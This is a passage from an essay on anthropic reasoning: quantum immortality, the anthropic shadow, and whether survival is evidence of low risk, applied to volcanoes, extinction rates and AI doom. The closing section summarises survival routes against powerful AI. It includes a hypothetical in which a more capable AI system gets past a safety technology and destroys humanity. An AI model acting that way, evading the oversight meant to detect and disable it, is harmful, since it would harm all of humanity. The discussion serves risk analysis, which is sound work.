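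An ageing person spends decades in such a state. Tegmark later set out three conditions for his experiment: a quantum event must decide the outcome, death must come before the player can become aware of the result, and the gun must be almost certain to kill rather than injure her. Most accidents and illnesses fail at least one of these. He now expects only ordinary odds of survival even in the gun experiment. The cosmologist Anthony Aguirre warns that it would be foolish and selfish to let the idea guide any life-or-death decision.

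*You Will Never Die* (2011), a blog post, argues that Tegmark should not have made an exception for gradual death. A slow decline is still the sum of countless quantum events, each of which could go either way. In some branch they all go well, and a Tegmark in that branch would watch other people decline while he survived through a remarkable series of coincidences.

Such a branch may exist, but the immortalist's rule gives you no reason to expect it. The rule excludes only branches where you have no successor. Suppose dying takes 100 steps, each of which removes 1% of your original awareness. At each step, 99% of the branch weight goes to a slightly less aware version of you and 1% to a version that stays as it was. Until the last step, you have a successor in both branches, so the rule excludes nothing and you should expect to go on fading. The rule first excludes a branch at the last step,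 when you are likely to have only about 1% of your original awareness left.

David Lewis thought the argument for certain survival had a terrifying corollary, that people go on deteriorating for ever without quite dying. Aranyosi thinks other futures are more likely. If consciousness must continue, and not just life, you should expect either to avoid serious injury or to spend almost all of eternity unconscious, with brief moments of waking that you do not remember. Neither Lewis's future nor an eternity of near-unconsciousness requires medicine to stop ageing. If the guarantee of survival protects Ada only at the end of her natural decline, it does not assure her that anyone will prevent the decline.

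The distant copies in Turchin's big world immortality change the problem because they do not have to develop from Ada's present state. The usual objection is that a survivor's share of the world keeps shrinking. Turchin replies that merging timelines could make up for the loss.

Suppose a vast universe contains 10,000 exact copies of Ada at forty, and 1,000 of them live in regions where medicine is about to stop ageing. About 500 of these will reach 540, along with perhaps one of the other 9,000. If any survivor counts as Ada, she can be practically certain of surviving, and nearly all the survivors will be in regions where medicine stops ageing. But nine in ten of today's copies live in regions where it won't, and they can be just as certain of surviving, because a survivor elsewhere counts as them too. Ada's certainty is therefore no evidence that medicine will soon stop ageing where she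 lives.

The copies of Ada do not stay exact, because their memories diverge once some of them receive the treatment. When an untreated Ada is dying at ninety after growing frail, a healthy woman who remembers being cured at sixty is no longer a copy of her. Anyone who continues from the dying Ada's last moment must remember the same untreated old age and then recover in some other way. Turchin mentions aliens who arrive with a cure, waking up in a simulation, and resurrection by a superintelligent AI, perhaps after cryonics. Any of these could happen even if doctors never learned to stop ageing.

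## What survival teaches once it has happened

In a case devised by the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner stands blindfolded in front of fifty expert marksmen. They all fire, and he finds that he is still alive. Leslie asks whether the prisoner should now suspect that they meant to miss. Unlike Ada, who only expects to survive, the prisoner knows that he has.

Suppose he had thought there was a one in a million chance that the marksmen had orders to miss. Suppose also that each marksman, expert or not, would miss by accident half the time. The chance that all fifty would miss by accident is then (1/2)^50, or about 1 in 10^15. If they had orders to miss, all fifty were certain to miss. The ratio of these probabilities gives a Bayes factor of about 10^15, which turns odds of a million to one against the orders into about a billion to one in favour.

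The philosopher Elliott Sober has argued that the prisoner learns nothing about the marksmen's intentions from surviving. Unlike a bystander, he could not have seen himself dead. If he observes anything at all, he will observe that he is alive, whether the marksmen meant to hit or miss him. His observation therefore has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, as in the case of Eddington's fisherman, whose net could catch only large fish. Leslie accepts that the prisoner could not have observed his own death, but thinks that fifty misses still need explaining.

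*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) explains why the comparison with the net is weaker than it looks. The fisherman should also ask whether the size of the holes in his net is evidence about the pond. Normally it is not, but if he knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, it is excellent evidence that the pond has no small ones. So the fact that he could not have caught a small fish does not by itself settle what he can learn.

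Thomas gives a similar example about diet. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat Mediterranean food, their ages are no evidence that the food is healthy, since he would have found centenarians whether or not it was. If he instead picks ten young people at random who eat it, and all of them reach 100, that is strong evidence that the food is healthy. The prisoner is like one of the young people, because he was there before anybody fired. Whether he survives to observe anything depends on what the marksmen meant to do.

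Toby Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) uses a decision to test whether you can learn anything from surviving. You pick one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000, and the other fires once in 1,000. You point your gun at your head, pull the trigger and survive, and then you have to play again. If you learned nothing from surviving, you would have no reason to prefer either gun for the second round. But planning to keep the same gun gives you about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while planning to switch gives you a chance of about 1 in 1,000, because you are sure to use the dangerous gun once. After you survive the first round, keeping the gun gives you a 99.8% chance of surviving the second.

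Jonas Moss, a commenter, first defended the view that the survivor has no information about which gun she holds. He then conceded that nobody can coherently treat their own existence as certain when learning from the first round but as uncertain when deciding about the second. His original objection now carries a note that he no longer endorses it. The concession does not affect an immortalist who was certain of surviving with either gun, because for him the Bayes factor is 1.

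### The eruptions nobody recorded

A species that has survived natural disasters seems to be in the same position as the prisoner. Yet Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that such a species will tend to underestimate the danger. Their example is a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba, in Sumatra, which may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people 74,000 years ago. Suppose that such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years, and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Humanity can then reach the end of the period in two ways:

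eruption, and humanity survives: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

no eruption: 0.5

The eruption occurs in 1/11 (0.05 out of 0.55) of the histories with survivors. Survivors who estimate the risk from their own past will therefore get 1/11 on average, although the true chance is 1/2. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the true chance is 5.5 times the estimate. This factor grows without limit as eruptions become deadlier. The researchers say we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone.

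They think the shadow affects hazards whose frequency we know mainly from traces on Earth, such as supervolcanoes and asteroid impacts, but matters less for exploding stars, which astronomers can also count in other galaxies. They reject a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon at higher energies for 4.5 billion years without destroying either.

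Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) had already made the same claim in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* about events that would permanently sterilise a whole region of space. They argued that the survival of life on Earth for nearly four billion years does not rule out that such an event typically strikes a region every 10,000 years, because observers can find themselves only where none has struck.

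Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that would not be distorted by the fact that only survivors can observe it. For example, no planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole, and most such collapses would have left people here to notice. Vacuum decay would leave no such evidence, because its bubble would destroy observers before they could see it coming, so they used the date Earth formed, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier, before a bubble reached their region. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that it strikes a given place at most about once in a billion years.

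Adrian Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, replied that the argument fails for most kinds of catastrophe. An asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed. If asteroids strike at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is as likely to last five billion years as one that formed early, so the Earth's formation date is no evidence about the risk from asteroids. In their extended paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes in the first version, and they need the date only for vacuum decay.

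### A witness on Mars

Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the 1/11 but denies that anyone should multiply a historical frequency by 5.5. In his model, Jack is the latest in a long line of Earthlings, one per generation. Before each generation there is some fixed chance of an eruption, and each eruption has a known chance of ending life. Jack counts the past eruptions to estimate the chance of another. Thomas says that if the record is long enough, Jack should expect the true chance to be close to the frequency he has counted, just as he would with a coin he had tossed many times.

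The argument has three claims. First, long survival is evidence that eruptions are rare. Second, given that life has survived, the frequency of eruptions in the record is evidence that the true rate is higher. Third, these two effects cancel, so the record is a reliable guide to the true rate.

A short record shows the cancellation. If the chance of surviving an eruption is still 10% and Jack's record contains one eruption in eleven periods, someone who corrects for the shadow would multiply the observed frequency of 1/11 by 5.5 and put the true chance of an eruption at 1/2. The table compares the two values.

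| What Jack takes into account | Probability if the chance is 1/2 | Probability if the chance is 1/11 | Which value it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives eleven periods | 0.14% | 39.1% | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| One eruption, given that life survives | 38.6% | 9.9% | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Survival and one eruption together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |
| One eruption, ignoring survival | 0.54% | 38.6% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

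If the chance of an eruption in each period were 1/2, life would hardly ever last eleven periods, so Jack's existence is strong evidence against that value. The correction for the shadow uses only the second row. Once Jack includes his survival, he gets the same answer as somebody who ignored it and treated the eruptions as coin tosses, because life had a 10% chance of surviving each eruption, however likely the eruption was.

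Thomas compares survival to a dog's silence. Jacob tosses a coin many times to find out whether it is biased, and his dog has a known chance of barking each time she sees heads. If he has counted the heads, the dog's silence makes no difference to his estimate of the bias. Thomas thinks defenders of the anthropic shadow commit base-rate neglect, like a patient who takes a negative test as proof of health and forgets how likely the disease was beforehand.

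The same reasoning covers eruptions that nobody could survive. Jack knows before he looks at any rocks that his record contains none of these. Ćirković and colleagues would therefore give the record no weight, but Thomas thinks Jack should be confident that the chance of such an eruption is close to zero, just as he would be about a coin's chance of landing heads after 1,000 tails in a row.

Jacob, however, would have been there to hear the dog bark, and Jack could not have found a fatal eruption in his past. To test whether this matters, Thomas adds a parallel line of Martians who face no danger of extinction. Jill, the Martian of Jack's generation, would have existed even if life on Earth had ended, and she could have discovered that it had. She reasons about the Earth's record as she would about a coin. If she and Jack share everything they know about both planets, they differ only in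 that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Exactly one Jack and one Jill exist whatever the rate of eruptions, so this difference is no evidence about the rate, and Jack should agree with Jill.

Thomas acknowledges that one could dispute the premise that Jill matches her credence in an eruption to its chance. People ordinarily do this with coins, but eruptions also affect how many people ever live. If Jill did not yet know who she was, finding out would be evidence for worlds with fewer people, just as the number 1 on the door was evidence for the smaller population. Her credences therefore cannot match the chances both before and after she finds out. Thomas would have them match afterwards, in her normal situation, and "let the chips fall where they may" in the bizarre earlier state. Somebody who accepts the doomsday argument would have them match beforehand. That would change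 Jill's answer as well as Jack's, so it would not show that Jack's survival hides anything from him.

### Two hundred thousand years

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use survival as evidence about all natural dangers at once, including unknown ones. They assume a constant extinction rate μ, so that the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt), and take *Homo sapiens* to be at least 200,000 years old. Two possible rates give very different chances of lasting so long:

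1 in 100 million a year: e^(−0.002) = 99.8%

7 in 100,000 a year: e^(−14), or about one in a million

Our survival so far therefore favours the lower rate by about a million to one. This is a Bayes factor, so someone who started out a million times more confident in the higher rate would end up undecided. A record that starts with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, counts just as strongly against any rate above about 1 in 140,000 a year.

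Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then ask whether the shadow biases their result. A species may need a long time to develop language and science, and until then it cannot study its own past. They try four models of this delay. If science depends on a single chance step, the bias changes their limits by less than a factor of two, however rare the step is. This is because, in a very dangerous world, the few species that developed science would have done so quickly, before they went extinct, and would therefore observe a short past. The bias becomes severe only if the delay is nearly fixed. If science always takes exactly 200,000 years, every species that can ask the question has lasted at least that long, and on their adjusted calculation its age is no evidence. They consider a fixed delay implausible.

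Thomas argues that they did not need to rule it out. Their adjustment takes for granted that humans became observers at some point, although this is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. On the fixed delay, a species facing the higher rate had only one chance in a million of getting that far. What we know is that humans are still here and have already become observers, which has the probability:

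P(observers by now, given that humans are still here) × e^(−μt)

The first factor does not depend on the extinction rate, so it cancels when we compare two rates. On all four models, survival still favours the lower rate by a million to one.

He corrects the argument about vacuum decay in the same way. To avoid a bias, Tegmark and Bostrom took it for granted that observers evolved, and so discarded useful evidence. They found at 95% confidence that sterilising events are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. If the survival of our region for 13.7 billion years also counts as evidence, the figure rises to about 4.5 billion.

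Thomas's paper is still a working paper of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and it seems to have no journal version or published reply. People continue to use the anthropic shadow. akarlin (2025), in *[Crosspost] Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, applies it to world politics, and a commenter there complains that otherwise reasonable people will believe in magic if somebody renames it.

### A coin that may be deadly

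King, who also devised the truthful genie example, argued in 2023 that reasoning about death needs no special rule. He imagines a coin with a zero on one side and a one on the other. You think the coin is equally likely to be fair or to always land on zero. Before each toss, you state the probability of a one, and your friend Timmy gets up to 1,000 cookies, depending on your accuracy. If the coin lands on one, you die and the game ends, but Timmy keeps his cookies.

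You have now seen seven zeros. A believer in the shadow reasons that you would be dead after any other result, so the zeros are no evidence, and the next toss still has a 25% chance of killing you. An ordinary update counts the zeros as evidence, because a fair coin had a 1 in 128 chance of landing on zero seven times. The probability that the coin is fair falls to 1/129, and the probability that you die on the next toss is 1/258. If you had to choose a rule for Timmy's benefit before the first toss, you would choose the ordinary update. King calculates that the believer's rule would lose Timmy about 30 cookies on average in that round alone.

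King then imagines that instead of dying you turn into a ghost who feels nothing and can do nothing. Every outcome has the same value as before, so the best plan is the same. But you now never stop existing, so no outcome is hidden from you. One commenter objects that people who expected to feel something after death would plan differently. King replies that the ghost stage begins, by definition, only when all experience has ended.

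Survivors can still be in great danger. Suppose you die only if two such coins both land on one, and you have seen each of them do so, but never on the same toss. You now know both are fair, so the next toss has a 25% chance of killing you. A commenter offers a case like this as a genuine anthropic shadow. King agrees with the figure but points out that it would be the same if two ones opened a box with a diamond inside instead of killing you. A near miss is evidence of danger because it shows that part of the mechanism works, whether or not anyone could have survived the disaster.

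A long series of lucky escapes calls for a different explanation. A familiar example is a particle collider that breaks down whenever somebody is about to switch it on. According to King, the breakdowns support the hypothesis that something is preventing the collider from running. He calls such a protector an "anthropic angel" and counts quantum immortality as one example. Someone who believes in the anthropic shadow would instead take the breakdowns as evidence that the collider would destroy the world. But they are equally likely if the collider is harmless, just as Nesov's thousand heads were equally likely with an empty gun.

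Suppose you think there is a one in a million chance that something always intervenes to protect you, and that you would otherwise have a 50% chance of escaping each time. After twenty escapes, the protector is about as likely to exist as not, and after thirty the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in its favour. You should then expect to escape again, whereas the anthropic shadow argument implies you should fear that your luck is about to run out. The protector may be something ordinary. One commenter suggests that if the breakdowns that saved you all have the same cause, you might suspect an incompetent cleaning company.

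### One planet or a great many

Both standard assumptions about observers lead to the same conclusion in a simple case. Jessica Taylor (2023), in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, a post that also has the title *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, examines the claim that surviving the Cold War is no evidence about the danger of nuclear war. In her model there is only one inhabited world. A cold war has a 99% chance of ending humanity if the underlying risk is high and a 10% chance if it is low, and the two are equally likely at the start. A billion people live before the war, and if humanity survives, another billion live after it. You find yourself among the later billion. Under SSA, the two hypotheses get these weights:

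high risk: 0.5 × 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.0025

low risk: 0.5 × 0.90 × 1/2 = 0.225

The odds are 90 to 1 in favour of low risk, and your credence in high risk falls from 50% to 1.1%. SIA also gives 90 to 1, because every world that remains possible contains two billion people.

The agreement depends on those equal populations. Suppose a low-risk world would eventually contain 1,000 billion people instead of two billion, and you know you are in the first billion after the war. SIA still gives 90 to 1 in favour of low risk. Under SSA, your early position is so unlikely in a low-risk world that the odds become 5.6 to 1 in favour of high risk. This is the doomsday argument again, and it depends on how many people are still to come, whereas the shadow is supposed to hide past catastrophes.

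Taylor also reports Michael Vassar's objection that a nuclear war would probably leave some survivors, who would rebuild. If the danger had been high all along, most people living after a cold war would therefore find traces of a nuclear war in their past, but we find none.

Crisford thinks the anthropic shadow is more plausible if there are a great many inhabited planets. On a single planet, survival is less likely if catastrophes are common, so it is evidence that they are rare. With enough planets, some are sure to have observers after a million years whatever the rate of catastrophes, so the existence of such observers is no longer evidence of a low rate. The case for the shadow then depends on the reference class.

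Jack's record shows how much survival teaches. Suppose a vast number of planets have the same chance of an eruption, and each has the same constant population for as long as its people survive. You live on one of them after eleven periods, and your record contains one eruption.

| How you count yourself | Which chance of an eruption you should favour |
|---|---|
| SSA, only observers living after exactly eleven periods | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
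| SSA, observers living at any time up to then | 1/11, by 20 to 1 |
| SSA, all observers who ever live | 1/11, by 13 to 1 |
| SIA | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

Only the narrowest reference class produces a shadow. It leaves out everybody who lived earlier, including those on planets that later died, and a similar exclusion was the only reason SSA kept the sleeper's guess at 10% after he woke. The two wider classes give less than 72 to 1 because they also treat your early position as evidence against a long future. Crisford describes the result for such classes as the naive estimate plus the doomsday argument. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) examines that argument for a universe with many civilisations and finds that its conclusion is only mildly pessimistic for many reasonable starting credences.

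Outside a model with numbered periods, it is also hard to say who belongs in the narrow class. Crisford asks whether other beings live at the same point in history as us if their planet is 4.5 billion years old, if their life began 3.7 billion years ago, or if they have had language for 100,000 years. He cites Bostrom's own standard, that anthropic conclusions deserve scientific respect only if they hold for a reasonable range of reference classes. Jill's testimony supports the same conclusion. If she had watched one of these planets from the beginning, she would favour 1/11 by 72 to 1, however many other planets there were, and she could tell the inhabitants this.

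### Being alive at forty

Ada can learn from her own past in the same way. Suppose she used to think there was a 50% chance that she carried an inherited heart condition that kills half its carriers before forty. Now that she is forty, that probability falls to a third. She has a sound reason to expect a longer life than she did before, and she doesn't need to correct for the fact that she could not have noticed her own death.

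But reaching forty is not evidence that medicine will one day stop ageing, because she was just as likely to reach forty if medicine never does. If F is true, the good news about her heart might raise her chance of surviving 500 years from 50% to 60%. Her overall chance of surviving would then rise from 5% to about 6%, but the probability of F would stay at 10%.

Humanity's survival record has a similar limit. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that surviving for 200,000 years does not guarantee that we will survive dangers our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear and biological warfare.

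Sometimes past survival is evidence about the favourable state itself. Take the doomer who gives a 10% chance to being wrong about AI. Suppose she thought that each of the last three generations of AI systems had an even chance of killing everyone if she was right, and no chance if she was wrong. Her survival then has a Bayes factor of 8 in favour of her being wrong, which raises the 10% to 47%. If she had expected danger only from some later, more capable generation, the factor would be 1. She would gain another factor of 8 only after surviving three more generations with the same odds.

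## Bets and plans that count only if you survive

We can measure the sleeper's confidence at bedtime by asking what he would pay for a ticket that pays a dollar if he guessed right. In the comments under Miller and Turchin's post, Turchin suggests using bets to avoid the puzzles about the first-person perspective. He argues that a rational agent betting on how he will survive should bet on having guessed the digit.

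### What the ticket is worth

Suppose first that the sleeper rejects quantum immortality and accepts the ordinary odds: 10% for a right guess, 0.7% for surviving a wrong one and 89.3% for dying. The ticket pays out tomorrow, and his fair price is the one at which he expects to break even.

If he pays tonight, with money he could have spent on dinner, he gives up the price whatever happens and has a 10% chance of a dollar:

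price = 0.1 × $1 = 10 cents

Now suppose that nobody pays anything until tomorrow, and that he cares only about money he lives to use. If he guessed right, he gains a dollar minus the price p. If he guessed wrong and wakes anyway, he loses p. If he dies, his estate gets the bill, which doesn't bother him. The price is fair when his possible gain and loss balance:

0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.007 × p

p = 0.1/0.107 = 93.4 cents

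If he cares about his heirs' money as much as his own, he must also count the cases in which the estate pays:

0.1 × (1 − p) = (0.007 + 0.893) × p

p = 10 cents

Between these extremes, the price he should pay depends on how much he cares about his heirs, even though his beliefs stay the same. If their money matters half as much to him as his own, he should pay 18 cents, and if it matters a tenth as much, 51 cents.

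The 93.4 cents measures his credence in the guess, conditional on his survival. He doesn't care what happens to the money after he dies, so his death would in effect cancel the bet. A man who thinks he will probably be dead by morning can therefore pay 93.4 cents for the ticket without believing in quantum immortality.

The table compares him with two men who are certain of waking. All three care only about money they can use themselves.

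| What the sleeper believes | Price if he gives up part of tonight's dinner | Price if everyone pays tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| He will probably die | 10 cents | 93.4 cents |
| He will wake, and conditions across hypotheses | 93.4 cents | 93.4 cents |
| He will wake, and rescales within each hypothesis | 10 cents | 10 cents |

We could tell from the two prices which man we are dealing with only if we already knew what he cares about. Someone who offers 10 cents both times may expect seven heads to save him, or he may expect to die and want to leave his children some money. Even the first column depends on his having a use for money tonight. If he has already eaten and the shops are closed, he might as well pay 93.4 cents tonight, however likely he thinks he is to die.

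The results of the bets don't settle the matter either. If all 12,800 players from the frequency test buy tickets tonight for 90 cents, the seller takes in $11,520 and pays out $1,280. But the 1,370 survivors paid only $1,233 of the $11,520 and collect the whole $1,280, so as a group they are $47 ahead. Turchin says the crux is whether an agent should treat his declining measure as a partial death, and that is mostly a question about what to care about.

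### A fund and a reputation

Miller and Turchin give the example of a doomer who is investing for the distant future. She can spend the money only if humanity survives, so they say she needs to know the likely cause of its survival. They assume that if she is wrong about the danger, the main reason will probably be that AI reaches human level in only some important areas. If she is right, they assume AI will become very powerful quite soon, so if humanity gets lucky, a company that relies heavily on AI, such as Microsoft, will bring the highest returns.

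An example with invented returns shows why this matters. An AI-heavy fund multiplies her money by 10 if she is right and humanity survives by luck, but by only 1.5 if she is wrong. An ordinary fund triples it either way. As before, her odds are the same as the sleeper's.

| What she believes about survival | AI-heavy fund, average return per dollar | Ordinary fund |
|---|---|---|
| Certain, conditioning across hypotheses | $2.06 | $3.00 |
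| Certain, rescaling within each hypothesis | $9.15 | $3.00 |
| 10.7% likely | $0.22 | $0.32 |

A doomer who expects to die should choose the ordinary fund, just like an immortalist who conditions across hypotheses. Her doubt about surviving reduces both returns by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect which is larger. She can find this answer in the last row of the table without assuming quantum immortality, although Miller and Turchin say she will find it nearly impossible to invest well if she gives up on estimating the cause of her survival.

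The amount she saves is better evidence of whether she expects to survive than the fund she picks. If a dollar is worth as much to her now as later, she should spend it today if she expects only 32 cents back, but invest it if she is sure of getting three dollars. Caring about her heirs makes no difference, because a catastrophe that kills everyone would leave no heirs. The example also requires her to hold the investment until the danger has passed. If AI companies become very valuable before the catastrophe, she could sell her shares and spend the money first.

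The other example is somebody who cares a great deal about status and will support the doomers in public only if later generations will think her wise for it. If humanity survives by luck, Miller and Turchin expect those generations to recognise how lucky they were and to admire the people who saw the danger. If the doomers are wrong, they will look foolish. If the doomers are right and humanity is unlucky, nobody will be left to admire them.

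Someone who is 90% sure of disaster should keep quiet if she cares only about what later generations think, because any survivors will probably find that she was wrong. On the luck view, she should speak up, because she would be 90% confident that they will find she was right. Miller and Turchin suggest that people who care about status might therefore speak up if somebody persuaded them that the simple Bayesian estimate goes too far.

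Her silence would be poor evidence of what she believes, just as the 93.4-cent price was. She might also care about her reputation among people alive today and about the chance that a warning would help prevent the disaster.

### Playing Russian roulette for money

Neither the ticket nor the choice of fund changes anyone's chance of surviving. Offers that do change it are a different matter. Suppose a quantum coin will kill a player painlessly in her sleep if it lands tails and pay her $10 if it lands heads. Let L be the value she places on staying alive, in dollars, and count her death as zero. If she weighs every branch, the comparison is:

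play: 0.5 × (L + 10)

refuse: L

She should refuse if her life is worth more than $10 to her. The selfish sleeper who would pay 93.4 cents for his ticket should refuse for the same reason. He doesn't care about money after his death, but he may care very much about not dying. His ticket could not affect his chance of waking, so its price did not depend on L.

An agent who ignores every branch without her in it compares L + 10 with L, so she plays, and she would play even if the prize were one cent. Turchin accepts that, if quantum immortality is true, an egoistic agent should play such a game under evidential decision theory, where you choose the act you would be happiest to learn you were going to perform. He thinks she should not play under causal decision theory, where you judge an act by its effects, or under updateless decision theory, where you follow the policy that looked best before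 you learned anything about your own situation.

The choice between evidential and causal decision theory seems to matter less than Turchin implies. An evidential agent will refuse the bet if she gives weight to every branch, and a causal agent will accept it if she cares only about the branches where she survives. Papineau's argument about the box of poison also depends on which branches a person counts.

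Her other values can also give her reason not to play. Turchin agrees that a mother who cares about her child would be stupid to play, since in most worlds the child would lose her. Nesov objects to ever ignoring one's declining share of the world. He compares it to arguing that you needn't pay attention to reality because some natural number represents you and all the natural numbers exist somewhere.

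A commenter under the post points out that an agent who accepts every such offer, however small the gain, survives in an ever smaller fraction of worlds, so other people will almost never meet one. After 20 rounds at even odds, the player has $200 in less than a millionth of the original branch weight. Turchin concedes that accepting every offer would be a bad policy to recommend, because he would soon find himself in an empty world. He also mentions the writer Paul Almond's idea that a whole civilisation might play together. Its members would then not lose one another, and the practice could explain why we see no aliens.

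### Planning for the worlds you can change

People who work to prevent a catastrophe often say that they plan for the worlds in which their actions matter. This can lead to very different plans from assuming that they will survive, although the two sound similar.

A researcher might divide the possibilities into three kinds of world. Nothing she does changes the outcome in safe worlds, where AI turns out to be harmless, or in hopeless worlds, where it kills everyone. In open worlds, humanity has a 5% chance of surviving without her work and a 7% chance with it.

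| Kind of world | Her credence | Credence if she assumes survival without her work | What her work adds overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10% | 95.2% | 0 |
| Open | 10% | 4.8% | 0.2 percentage points |
| Hopeless | 80% | 0% | 0 |

She should plan entirely for the open worlds, because they are the only ones she can improve. If she treated survival as certain, she would conclude that she almost certainly lived in a safe world and had no need to work. She can plan for the open worlds while still giving them only a 10% probability, and she should use that probability for other purposes, such as deciding how much to save or what to tell a friend who asks about the danger.

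It is a mistake to treat a plan that counts only if you survive as a reason to believe you will. One forum author argued from humanity's survival so far to a particular approach to AI. After a reader took the argument this way, the author added that it absolutely did not mean "we should assume alignment is easy because we'll die if it's not". Another participant observed that we shouldn't condition on having solved alignment, because we haven't solved it yet.

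Yudkowsky gave a broader warning in "Death with Dignity", an essay from April 2022. He thought humanity was very likely to fail, and urged people to keep improving its odds without pretending that they were good. He worried about people who respond to each discouraging fact by reasoning that if it were true, everyone would be doomed anyway, so they might as well assume it was false. People who do this rarely stop at one such assumption. If the researcher makes four, each with a 1 in 5 chance of being true, she is planning for a world with a probability of 0.16%. Even a scheme that would raise the chance of survival by 50 percentage points in that world adds only 0.08 points overall, less than half of what her ordinary work adds.

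A reply to Yudkowsky, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, makes the best case for planning around an unlikely success. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, an "out" is a card that could still win the game for a player who is losing. Suppose she will draw one more card before she loses, and one of the 40 cards left in her deck would save her. She should play as though that card were coming, but she knows the chance is only 2.5%, so she should not bet on it at even money.

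The reply accepts Yudkowsky's warning about convenient assumptions, but distinguishes them from things that must go right for humanity to survive. If success requires several unlikely developments, somebody can sensibly work on one of them without expecting the others to happen. The author thinks the strategy is the same as Yudkowsky's and only the attitude differs. Talk of dying can discourage people from looking for good plans, and a leading alignment researcher had told the author that constant predictions of failure had hurt their motivation.

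Commenters object that a card player knows what is in her deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. A person who plays for the outs she can think of may ruin others without noticing. For example, the next few turns might go less badly than she fears. If there is a 10% chance of that, and she gives up her defences to use a card with a 2.5% chance, she worsens her position. Another commenter points out that a plan that does great damage is much easier to think of than one that solves the problem, so even a few people who misunderstand the advice could outweigh the good it does.

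### Four ways humanity might survive

Listing possible routes to survival helps with this problem, provided we don't assume that we will survive. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four. In a technical plateau, scientific obstacles prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In the alignment story, such systems exist but their goals keep them from destroying us. In the oversight story, people reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems.

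Cappelen and colleagues treat the four as layers of protection. They estimate the chance that each layer works if all the earlier ones have failed, then multiply the chances of failure to get the probability that AI destroys humanity. If each layer has a 50% chance of working, that probability is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%.

The same estimates give the probability of each route to survival. One example is an "alignment fan", who gives the four layers chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%. Another is a pessimist, who gives each layer 10%.

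| Outcome | Alignment fan | Alignment fan, given survival | Pessimist | Pessimist, given survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10% | 12.8% | 10% | 29.1% |
| Cultural plateau | 18% | 23.0% | 9% | 26.2% |
| Alignment | 36% | 45.9% | 8.1% | 23.6% |
| Oversight | 14.4% | 18.4% | 7.3% | 21.2% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 21.6% | 0% | 65.6% | 0% |

The alignment fan thinks the alignment layer has a 50% chance of working, but she gives the alignment story only 36% because there is a 28% chance that one of the plateaus makes that layer unnecessary. The columns headed "given survival" show how likely each route was to be the one taken if humanity survives, so they don't show that it will survive.

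The commentary *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) observes that debates about AI usually start from humanity's survival and ask how likely a catastrophe is. Cappelen and colleagues start from destruction and ask what might prevent it. The starting point can influence which possibilities people notice, but it shouldn't change the final probabilities.

The estimates are open to dispute. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, argues that Cappelen and colleagues fail to show that extremely powerful AI systems would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. If that criticism led the alignment fan to raise her 50% estimate to 80%, her probability of destruction would fall from 21.6% to 8.6%. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, points out the limits of such "linear" models. The layers may depend on one another. Competition between countries, for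 instance, could both prevent a ban and weaken oversight. Someone who gave every layer an even chance for lack of better information, and ignored such connections, would then underestimate the danger.

Cappelen and colleagues also consider survival by incredible good luck, in which powerful AI systems try to destroy humanity but something goes wrong every time. An immortalist who rescales within each hypothesis would have to assign most of the pessimist's 65.6% to this scenario. Cappelen and colleagues are concerned with the next few thousand years, over which humanity would have to be lucky repeatedly. If it had a 1 in 128 chance of surviving each attempt, its chance of surviving two would be 1 in 16,384.

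The routes to survival need different plans. A technical plateau requires almost nothing of us, so the researcher would have little reason to plan for it even if it were the most likely way to survive. For alignment, Cappelen and colleagues recommend technical research and treating AI systems well enough that they have reason to cooperate. Oversight needs better tools to detect and disable dangerous systems.

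Plans for one route can also interfere with another. In one of Cappelen and colleagues' scenarios, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Since the city is unharmed, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that we should let accidents happen, because preventing one avoids its harm and may have little effect on the chance of a ban. They recommend preparing to use any accident, or near accident, to win support for a ban. If the researcher had assumed that oversight would save her, she would have had no reason to prepare to do this.
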